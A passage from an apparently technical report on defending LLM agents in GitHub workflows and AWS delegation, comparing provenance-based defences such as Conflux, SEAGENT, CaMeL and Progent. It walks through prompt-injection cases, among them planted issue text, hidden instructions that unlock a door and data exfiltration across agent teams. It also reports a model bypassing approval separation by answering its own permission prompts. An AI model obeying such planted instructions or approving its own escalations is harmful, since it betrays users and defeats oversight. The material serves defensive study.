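The write job could become a confused deputy, because it acts on the agent's requests with permissions that the agent lacks. For example, if a developer opens issue 12 and text in a log file causes the agent to request a comment on issue 40 instead, the write job's permissions would not block the comment, because they cover both issues.

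GitHub prevents this by deciding the target when the write job runs. By default, the job comments on the issue that triggered the workflow and ignores any issue number the agent supplies. The workflow's author can instead name a fixed issue. The agent can choose the issue only if the author has set the target to "*" (any issue). In our example, the comment appears on issue 12, where it may make no sense but does less harm.

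To permit requests to other repositories, the author has to list each repository by its exact name. Without a list, the job rejects all such requests.

The specification applies the target rules to each type of request separately. It did not apply them to requests to add labels, remove labels or update issues until September 12, 2026. An auditor should therefore check that the rules cover each type of request a workflow uses.

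### Notes that pass from one run to another

Agents can keep notes in a shared cache, so one run can influence another without sending it a request. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's pull request and saves a note that a certain package is safe. A later run, which is supposed to work only from reviewed code, might read the note and install the package.

To prevent this, GitHub gives each run one of four trust levels, based on the content its policy lets it read:

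| Level | Content | Notes the run can read |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | Reviewed and merged into the main branch | Merged |
| Approved | From approved pull requests | Merged, approved |
| Unapproved | From open pull requests without approval | Merged, approved, unapproved |
| None | The workflow has no such policy | All |

The cache contains a Git repository with a branch for each level. Before the agent starts, a script opens the branch for the run's level and merges in the branches of all higher levels. If two notes conflict, the script keeps the one from the higher level. After the agent ends, another script saves the agent's changes only to the run's branch. A run at level ℓ can therefore read a note written at level *m* only if *m* ≥ ℓ.

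The name of each cache includes the trust level and a short code computed from the policy. A run normally loads only a cache that matches both, so changing the policy starts a new cache. But GitHub tries several names in turn, and the last one omits the trust level. GitHub keeps this last name so that older caches can be moved to the new system, and plans to remove it.

Until then, a run that finds no cache at its own level could load one from a lower level. It would still open its own branch, so it would not read the less trusted notes unless someone had tampered with the Git repository. GitHub lists tampering by a compromised runner as a remaining risk. GitHub also puts files from a cache with no Git history on the merged branch, which gives files of unknown origin the highest trust.

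### Permitted requests that do harm

An agent can pass all these checks and still request something harmful. GitHub acknowledges that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits, and recommends monitoring and periodic review.

In our example, text in an issue might lead the agent to propose a fix that also copies customer records to an outside server. The request has the right fields, stays within the limit of one pull request and targets the right repository. The second AI agent might notice the extra code, but by default it uses the same AI engine as the first, so the same attack may deceive both. If a developer merges the change, the release workflow deploys it, and the code runs with the execution role's access to the customer database, even though the agent never had any AWS permissions.

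An agent can also do harm by leaking data it reads. In *GitLost*, Levi describes a test in which an outsider got an agent to disclose data from private repositories. GitHub's specification now restricts, by default, how private data can flow to public places. In strict mode, the compiler rejects a workflow that turns this restriction off.

The harm a request can do depends on which request types the author allows. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a workflow may publish content or merge pull requests automatically, and its settings determine whether anyone reviews the result. An agent may also have permission to start other workflows. If it could start the release workflow, everything that workflow does with the agent's inputs would belong in *D*.

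InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. A team that creates its own write job must therefore supply the checks itself.

### Keeping workflow files and settings out of the agent's reach

The separation would fail if the agent could edit the file that defines it, because anyone who can edit a workflow can use its identities. The agent could give itself write permissions and use them in the next run.

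GitHub's first protection against this is to require a separate permission for changing workflow files, and a job token can never have that permission. A write job that uses its job token can therefore change the company's code but not its workflows. GitHub itself enforces this restriction, so it works even if the write job's own checks fail.

The write job also compares the agent's patch with a list of protected files. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists several kinds:

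- everything in the .github folder, where workflows live, and in any other top-level folder whose name starts with a dot
- instruction files for agents, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md
- files that list the packages a project uses
- CODEOWNERS, which names the people who must review changes to particular files

The dot folders often hold coding agents' approval settings. An agent that could edit CODEOWNERS might choose its own reviewers. If a patch touches a protected file, the workflow's author can have the job refuse the patch, open an issue for a person to decide, or allow the change.

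The list covers only what the write job sends back to the repository. The agent can still edit its local copy of these files during the run, so the agent's container has to limit what the agent could gain from those edits.

Some teams want an agent to maintain their workflows. To allow this, the workflow author has to supply a GitHub App, turn on a setting that lets the app's token write workflow files, and lift the protection on those files, so a single careless setting can't grant this access. But an agent that has it can propose changes to its own limits, and only the people who review the pull request can stop them.

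By default, a pull request from an agent does not start the project's automatic tests. A team can supply a token that starts them, which saves time but runs the agent's code before anyone has read it. The branch is normally in the project's own repository, so GitHub's restrictions on forks do not apply. The tests should therefore have access only to secrets that the agent is allowed to obtain.

### Compilation, the configuration hash and review

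An agentic workflow starts as one file containing a block of settings and the instructions for the agent. Before any run, a compiler turns the settings into an ordinary GitHub workflow. The compiler pins third-party steps to exact commits and, in strict mode, rejects write permissions for the agent. The agent's choices during a run cannot change which jobs exist or what permissions they have.

The compiler also computes a hash of the settings, a short code that changes if anyone edits them. When the workflow runs, GitHub's software recomputes the hash and opens an issue if it has changed.

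GitHub's documents conflict on how much protection this gives. The Safe Outputs specification lists the hash as a defence that prevents tampered workflows from running, but GitHub's *Frontmatter Hash Specification* (2026) states that it only detects outdated files and is not a security boundary. The second description is more accurate. The hash reveals when a developer has forgotten to recompile, but anyone with write access can edit the settings, recompile and commit both files with a matching hash. To stop deliberate changes, GitHub recommends requiring another person's review before anything reaches the main branch.

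The hash normally leaves out the instructions. GitHub's *Editing Workflows* explains that the agent loads them when it runs, so an edit takes effect in the next run without compilation. This makes the wording easy to improve, and it also lets anyone who can edit the file change what the agent asks for, though not what the write job may do. The company should require review for these edits too. An option described in GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference* extends the hash to the instructions, which would reveal an edit that nobody had compiled.

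### Temporary permissions that someone else grants

Some automations need a powerful permission only occasionally. For example, a repair agent might have to change a database's settings twice a year. The company could leave the permission in place all year, or let someone else grant it for each repair. In the second case, the agent requests the permission for a specific resource and length of time, a different identity approves the request, and the platform issues credentials that expire.

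This protects the company only if the agent cannot approve its own request. Let *K* be the identities that the agent controls or can take over, and let *A* be those that can approve. The rule is then

*K* ∩ *A* = ∅.

An agent with two identities could request an action as one and approve it as the other, so checking that the requester and approver have different names is not enough. Mythos Preview bypassed the separation between requester and approver more simply, by answering its own permission prompts.

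The same rule applies to pull requests. A single GitHub organisation setting lets workflows both create and approve them, so a company that turns it on to let agents propose fixes should check that no other workflow the agents control can approve those fixes. GitHub recommends limiting agents' reviews to comments, mainly so that they do not block people's work, and this also stops agents from approving pull requests.

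A time limit ends the session but does not undo what happened in it. In a one-hour session, an automation with permission to create roles could create a role that lasts for years. The company needs a second limit, on changes that outlast the session.

AWS combines both limits in its temporary delegation, which lets a software vendor access a customer's account. AWS's *Understanding permissions* gives the example of a vendor that processes data on the customer's servers and needs broad permissions for setup but much narrower ones afterwards.

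1. The vendor registers two policies with AWS. One is a template for the setup session, and the other is a permissions boundary for the role that the vendor will keep. AWS checks both for known mistakes, including some that could allow privilege escalation.
2. The vendor sends the customer a request and fills in the details that the template leaves open.
3. If the customer accepts, the vendor gets a temporary session. The session has the permissions of a user in the customer's account, limited to those in the template.
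4. During the session, the vendor creates servers, a storage bucket and a role, and attaches the boundary to the role.
5. The session ends. The vendor can still use the role to start and stop the servers, read the input data and write the results.

The two limits are

Session permissions = User's permissions ∩ Template

Role's effective permissions ⊆ Boundary.

Like any session policy, the template cannot give the vendor anything that the user lacks.

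Nobody can edit the boundary after registration. If the vendor later needs more access, it has to register a new boundary and send the customer another request. As with the setup workflow, the limit holds only if the template requires the boundary on every role the vendor creates or changes, and prevents the vendor from removing it.

AWS uses the same boundary for all of a vendor's customers, and it cannot be adjusted for individual customers, so a vendor whose customers have different needs may register a boundary that is broader than most of them require. The template avoids this problem because the vendor fills in the template's details for each request.

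### Emergency accounts

A company also has to plan for outages when the approval system is down or nobody is available to approve. Many companies keep an emergency account for this, with permanent administrator rights and credentials that nobody uses for ordinary work. In Kubernetes, a credential for the system:masters group can serve this purpose.

Such an account is an exception to the rule that another identity must approve, so only people should be able to use it. If the company stores the password in its usual secrets store, and an incident-response agent can read that store, the agent can do everything the account can, including approving its own requests. The company should keep the password where no automation can reach it, alert several people whenever someone signs in, and change the password afterwards.

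### How much protection an approval gives

A person who receives many harmless requests may start to approve them without reading them. Automations make this more likely because they can send mostly similar requests all day. An attentive person can also misjudge a situation, as OpenAI's staff did when they let the cybersecurity test continue after the first alert. This incident shows that giving a person the chance to intervene is not enough, although it doesn't show how often people wrongly approve requests, because it did not involve an approval request.

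GitHub asks people for approval less often, arguing in its specification that manual approval gates "create bottlenecks" and defeat the purpose of automation. The write job therefore handles routine requests by fixed rules, and workflow authors can reserve human review for code changes and protected files. This makes sense for comments and labels, which people can easily correct. The argument is weaker for merging code, because a merge can start a deployment before anyone notices a mistake.

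Delay is the most obvious drawback of approval. An agent that needs six approvals of ten minutes each waits an hour. Teams under pressure may respond by granting the permission permanently. But when an action is fast and irreversible, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, a person can help only if there is a pause beforehand.

GitHub's design reduces the number of pauses by collecting an agent's requests until the agent has finished, so a person can review them together. This suits tasks whose changes can wait until the end, but often not the work of a repair agent, which has to see whether one change worked before choosing the next.

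Approval is also weak if the approver sees only the agent's summary. An agent that has misunderstood its task will probably describe it wrongly too, and an agent following an attacker's instructions may hide them. Even a true summary can leave out the change that matters. For example, an agent might ask to "update the function's settings for the new release" when the update also gives the function an administrator role.

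The platform can address this by showing the approver the change itself. GitHub's preview mode must display every field of each request. When a change to a branch touches protected files and the write job opens an issue instead, the issue includes instructions for downloading the patch. For a change to an AWS policy, the company can add an automated comparison with the old version, which would show the approver any new access. These measures help only if the approver reads what the platform shows, and a harmful line can still go unnoticed in a patch that changes a hundred files, GitHub's default maximum.

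A person's approval must also apply only to the version they saw, or the agent could change the request afterwards. When an agent reviews a pull request, GitHub similarly attaches the review to the commit the agent read, even if someone has since added another.

Since approvers make mistakes, a cautious auditor can assume that they will accept every request. The auditor adds all the permissions approvers can grant to the automation's starting permissions, then searches again for everything the automation could reach. If that includes control of the whole account, the company's safety depends on nobody approving the wrong request. The company can reduce this risk by limiting what approvers can grant, as AWS does when the template and the boundary apply no matter who accepts the vendor's request.

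## Checking each action against everyone who influenced it

An agent can stay within its ceiling and send every write through a separate job, yet still act for someone who has no right to the result. The finance agent did this when an email led it to make a payment. Tighter limits on such a confused deputy help only so far, because the agent needs its permissions to serve legitimate users. A platform can instead record provenance, meaning who wrote the information that led to an action, and use it to decide whether to allow the action.

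### Two definitions of escalation for agents

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, which introduces a defence called SEAGENT, defines escalation as taking any action outside the smallest set that fulfils the user's request, including sending a message to another agent. In *Conflux*, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead define an action as an escalation if anyone who influenced it lacks permission for that action at the moment it happens.

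Suppose Ava asks an agent to look up the status of a repair in a report by her colleague Ben and add it to a customer's record. Ava has permission to update customer records, but Ben doesn't. Under SEAGENT's definition, the update is not an escalation, because it is what Ava asked for. Under the Conflux definition, it is an escalation, because the new value came from Ben's report.

The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose Ben is also allowed to update records, and his report contains a line telling any agent that reads it to close a second customer's account. If the agent obeys, it goes beyond Ava's request and escalates under SEAGENT's definition. It does not escalate under the Conflux definition, as long as both Ava and Ben have permission to close accounts. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt accept that an attacker who uses authority he already holds may do harm but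 has not escalated.

SEAGENT's definition is closer to what Ava would call misbehaviour, but nobody can compute T(*q*) in advance for an ordinary request, so SEAGENT has to approximate it. The Conflux definition needs only a record of who wrote what and a table of permissions. A filter that checks only the text cannot replace these, because if the same sentence could come from Ava or an outsider, the filter must allow both or refuse both.

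### The Conflux rule

Conflux calls anyone who can write information a principal, which includes other agents. Documents and databases count through their recorded authors. The check works as follows:

1. During the run, Conflux collects the authors of everything the model reads, including the user's request, documents, tool results and messages.
2. When the model proposes an action, Conflux adds the authors of any argument that affects authority, such as which record to change.
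3. If any author is unknown, or the set is empty, Conflux refuses the action.
4. Otherwise, it looks up each author in the company's existing access-control system and continues only if every one of them may perform the action now.
5. Separate checks on reading, visibility, consent and arguments can still refuse the action, but none of them can overturn a refusal.
6. Immediately before the action runs, Conflux makes the decision again with the current permissions.

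Let *X* be the set of authors and P(*u*) the actions that author *u* may perform. Then step 4 allows only the actions in

Permitted(*X*) = ⋂ P(*u*), taken over every *u* in *X*.

In the repair example, *X* = {Ava, Ben}. Conflux allows the update if Ben may update customer records and otherwise refuses it, even if his report is accurate and Ava wants the change. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no safe rule using only the recorded authors and the permission table could allow more. The company can therefore avoid the refusal only by changing Ben's permissions or keeping his report out of the action.

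Ava might try the second option by pasting Ben's text into a new document under her own name. This would make the rule unsafe, because an attacker's text could enter the same way. Conflux therefore requires a document made from other documents to keep all their authors.

If Ava asks for a calendar event and the agent has read only her request, the agent can create it. If the agent has also read an outsider's document, Conflux blocks the action, because the outsider is not allowed to create events in Ava's calendar. It does so even if the document is harmless, so the rule does not depend on recognising an attack.

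### Why the order of reading matters

Reading another person's text can never add to what the agent may do. Suppose *X* ⊆ *Y*, so *Y* contains everyone in *X* and perhaps others. Take any action *a* in Permitted(*Y*). Everyone in *Y* may perform *a*. Everyone in *X* is also in *Y*, so everyone in *X* may perform *a*, which puts *a* in Permitted(*X*). Therefore

*X* ⊆ *Y* ⟹ Permitted(*Y*) ⊆ Permitted(*X*).

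Planted text can still make the model propose anything at all, but Conflux will then judge the proposal with the attacker among its authors.

An agent can therefore also lose permissions it needs by reading something too early. Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a record from her own notes and to summarise a supplier's web page. Conflux allows the update if the agent makes it first, because only Ava has influenced it. If the agent opens the web page first, the supplier has influenced everything that follows, and Conflux blocks the update. The agent could also read the page in an isolated branch of the run whose contents never reach the branch that updates the record.

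Some tasks need those branches. Suppose one action uses Ava's document and only Ava may perform it, while another uses Ben's document and only Ben may perform it. An agent that reads both documents first can't perform either action. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest finishing Ava's action before opening Ben's document. Under their rule, this allows only the first action, because Ava is still among the authors when the agent reaches the second. The second action needs a branch that has read only Ben's document. If a single action needs both documents, neither reordering nor branching helps.

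### The theorem and its hardest assumption

The confinement theorem states that no action Conflux lets through is an escalation under its definition. It rests on five assumptions:

1. Every action with an outside effect goes through the check.
2. The records name everyone who influenced the action, including anyone who influenced the choice of tool, recipient or step, and copied text keeps its original authors.
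3. The software applies the rule as written.
4. The action that runs is exactly the one that Conflux checked, and no permission can change between the last check and the action. If one does change, the action fails.
5. The set of authors is known and not empty.

Everyone who actually influenced the action is in the recorded set (assumption 2). Conflux looked up each person in that set and found that they had permission (assumptions 3 and 5). Nothing ran without this check or after the check had gone out of date (assumptions 1 and 4). This proves that everyone who influenced the action had permission for it when it ran.

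The second assumption is the hardest to meet, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call it the most contestable. They describe an attacker who controls a gateway, passes on a harmless message from one trusted person, and holds back a conflicting message from another. The attacker changes what the agent does without writing anything the agent reads. The records list only the author of the delivered message, so the theorem does not apply.

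As a precaution, a company could record everyone who might have influenced an input, but this would block some of the agent's useful work. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of recording authors on 351 symbolic test cases, 208 of which included a task the agent could safely complete. Listing everyone who might have written an input gave an average of 8.6 people per case and blocked 35 of the 208 tasks. Listing only the actual contributors gave an average of 3.1 people and blocked none. Neither method allowed an escalation, whereas checking only the person who made the request allowed one in all 48 vulnerable cases.

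Meeting the fourth assumption also takes work, because an agent may spend a long time preparing an action after someone approves it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) studied agents whose authority changed in the meantime. When they received no notice of the change, all five models tested finished most of their tasks with unauthorised effects, even though their instructions stated the authorisation rule. Prompt notices prevented nearly all of these effects for three models and fewer for the other two. A notice works only if the model acts on it, so the paper proposes that the service itself check, when a change takes effect, that this exact change has a current approval.

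### Changes to the permission table

Ava might want to let Ben's report update this record once. The Conflux design describes such grants, which expire and can be used only once, but the running software rejects all delegation. The theorem therefore covers only the permissions already in the company's access-control system.

The theorem holds whether or not those permissions are sensible. If an agent works for an administrator and has read only her notes, everyone who influenced it has permission to change roles. Conflux would therefore let the agent give its own account a new role, which would be safe under the theorem. The company still needs grant-time checks and ceilings to prevent this.

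The theorem also does not cover messages, which Conflux controls through its visibility and consent checks, so it cannot rule out an agent leaking data or talking another agent into doing something. Permission for a kind of action does not make every instance of it safe. Even if Ben is allowed to make payments, his report can name the wrong recipient, and only the separate check on arguments might catch the error.

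### Tests of Conflux

A benchmark records what one model did on a fixed set of attacks, and another model might behave differently. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt therefore built two evaluators that do not run a language model. The first, SLED, takes a small formal description of a defence and tries every proposal a model could make, up to a set number of steps. It found no violation in five small configurations. In a separate test with a deliberately faulty defence, it found the unsafe branch in all five tasks that had one, but only when it could look ahead into the code that a nested run would execute.

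The search grows quickly. SLED finished searching to a depth of three in only three of 12 larger environments and hit its time limit in the rest.

The second evaluator, SLED-V, translates a defence into a form that a solver can check. It also deliberately weakens individual rules, because a property that still holds when a rule is weakened is not evidence that the rule works. Its reference model has one person, one action and one permission, which is far simpler than any real company.

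There is almost no evidence yet of how Conflux performs with a real agent. The available runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading text that contains planted instructions, were read-only. They therefore do not show whether Conflux would block a harmful write or how many useful writes it would refuse.

### SEAGENT's labels, graph and policies

SEAGENT cannot compute T(*q*), so it looks for flows of information that usually indicate a problem. It first labels the system's tools, agents and databases. Each tool gets five labels: what it acts on; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; whether its output is trusted; and whether its output is private. Agents are labeled for trust, and databases for trust and privacy. In the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

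During a run, SEAGENT builds a graph of users, agents, tool calls and databases, with an arrow wherever information passes from one to another. Before each tool call, it compares the graph with a set of policies. Each policy describes a path through the graph, sets conditions on the labels along it, and specifies whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. This is mandatory access control, meaning the rules apply to the whole system and no agent can waive them.

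Suppose a user installs a web browsing agent whose maker has hidden an instruction in it, and the same system contains an agent that controls the front door.

1. The user asks the browsing agent to search for something. SEAGENT draws an arrow from the user to that agent.
2. The browsing agent messages the door agent and asks it to unlock the door. SEAGENT adds a second arrow.
3. The door agent calls its unlocking tool. Before the call runs, SEAGENT finds a path from an untrusted agent to a highly sensitive tool. A policy forbids such paths, so SEAGENT blocks the call.

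The door agent has permission to unlock the door, so a check on its permissions alone would have allowed the call.

SEAGENT clears the graph after each request so that an earlier web search doesn't make a later, unrelated request look suspicious. If it cleared only the graph, an attack could remain in the agent's memory and take effect during the next request, so SEAGENT clears that memory too. A separate component stores past queries and tool results with their origins. If a later request needs one of them, SEAGENT puts it back into the agent's memory and restores its arrows in the graph.

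SEAGENT allows a call if no policy matches it, so a forgotten policy or a wrong label can let an attack through. Conflux, by contrast, refuses when information is missing. When SEAGENT asks the user about a call, the user can permanently allow that pattern, and the exception takes priority over the original policy. An agent that could answer the prompt itself could loosen its own limits.

### How SEAGENT performed

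*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* compares SEAGENT with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs each tool under a separate language model and checks calls against a plan. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against the undefended agent, 0.82% against IsolateGPT and 0% against SEAGENT.

SEAGENT also blocked every attack in an extended version of InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. On the same benchmark, IsolateGPT blocked all the instructions planted in tool results. But 43% to 55% of those planted in a database that its planning model consulted succeeded, because IsolateGPT does not isolate that model.

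The zero results are less general than they look, because the researchers wrote SEAGENT's four policies for the kinds of attack they tested and checked the labels by hand. They tested the confused deputy only on the front-door example because they lacked a large benchmark.

To measure the cost to ordinary work, they used API-Bank, a set of harmless tasks, rewritten so that each was a single request:

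| Tools the task needs | Correct calls, undefended | Correct calls, IsolateGPT | Correct calls, SEAGENT | Harmless tasks flagged, IsolateGPT | Harmless tasks flagged, SEAGENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% | 5.26% | 0% |
| Two | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% | 18.31% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% | 5.88% | 5.13% |

SEAGENT's last figure represents two false alarms. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia, which was labelled untrusted, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The user's task required those steps, so they were not escalations under the paper's definition. The paper suggests labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could plant instructions there that the system would treat as trusted.

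On the original multi-turn version of API-Bank, with the memory component switched on, SEAGENT averaged 68.29% correct calls, compared with 72.97% for the undefended agent. In a further test with teams of agents, SEAGENT completed slightly more travel-planning goals than an undefended team and clearly more mortgage goals. That test ran with policy enforcement switched off, so it does not measure how blocking actions affects task completion.

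### CaMeL and Progent

CaMeL, published in 2025, separates the choice of steps from the data. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), one language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted text when the program needs it. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each tool call against the developer's policies.

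A malicious document therefore cannot add a step to the program, but it may still change a value. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* tested this with a homeowner who asks an agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message, and CaMeL granted access to that ID. A stricter policy on that argument could have prevented this. Conflux would have blocked the action because the attacker may not grant access to the door. But if the daughter may not grant access either, Conflux would also have blocked the action when the message contained only her genuine ID.

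Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, limit each tool call with rules about the tool's name and arguments, such as "send Slack messages only to Alice". A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver then compares the new rules with the old ones, much as Zelkova compares AWS policies. Let A(*R*) be the calls that a set of rules *R* allows. Progent applies a change automatically only if

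A(*R*new) ⊆ A(*R*old).

Any other change needs approval, so planted text cannot quietly widen the rules.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test setup approved every request for wider rules. When a person reviewed the rules, attack success fell to 0%. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so a reviewer would see few requests. However, Progent does not track who influenced a call, so an attacker who can steer the agent can make any call the rules allow.

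| System | What it tracks | Where it decides | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflux | The authors of everything that led to an action | Just before the action takes effect | Each author's current permissions |
| SEAGENT | Paths between labelled agents, tools and databases | Before each tool call | System-wide policies |
| CaMeL | The origin of each value in the program | In the interpreter, at each tool call | The user's request and the developer's policies |
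| Progent | Tool names and arguments | At each tool call | Rules for the current task |

### Newer results on provenance

Provenance is easy to lose when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent treated the database text as untrusted but included it in its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

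The researchers' remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The teams completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

Two other recent systems combine provenance with limits on each call. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces how untrusted text could have influenced a call, and separately checks the call's effects against authority derived from the user's request. It had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. But the version the researchers tested can restore a call that the first check blocked, and their proof covers a stricter version that they did not test.

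*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a signed, short-lived permission for each call, but refuses it if a sensitive argument, such as a payment's recipient, appears only in untrusted text. On AgentDojo, this cut attack success from 33.23% to 0% with GPT-5.4, and from 45.63% to 5.09% with the older GPT-4o. Some of the remaining attacks used arguments or data fields that the policy had not marked. In the same GPT-4o test, Progent let through about as many attacks but completed fewer of the users' tasks while under attack, 59.64% compared with *AGENTCAP*'s 74.88%. The tests did not include attackers who adapt to the defence, which the paper leaves to future work.

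### Permitted actions that do harm together

Even when every author has permission for each action in a run, the company may forbid the combination, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing an outsider. The system in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) records the session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. To test this without relying on a model's judgement, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into each run. In AgentDojo's four domains, data theft fell from 75–100% to zero. Task completion also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

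Some violations do not show up even in a complete record of one run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why she is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday when her Monday appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Wednesday when it is a confidential interview. She is free on both days, so either offer is acceptable by itself, but the difference between them reveals which kind of appointment she has.

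A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot catch this leak, because each run could have come from an assistant that ignored the reason. Pandey and colleagues prove that this is true whatever model or method the monitor uses, and none of the six guardrails they surveyed compares runs. To find the leak, a company would have to run the assistant with the same free slots but different reasons, and compare the slots it offers. A language model's answers vary even when the reason stays the same, so the company would need many runs to tell a leak from chance.
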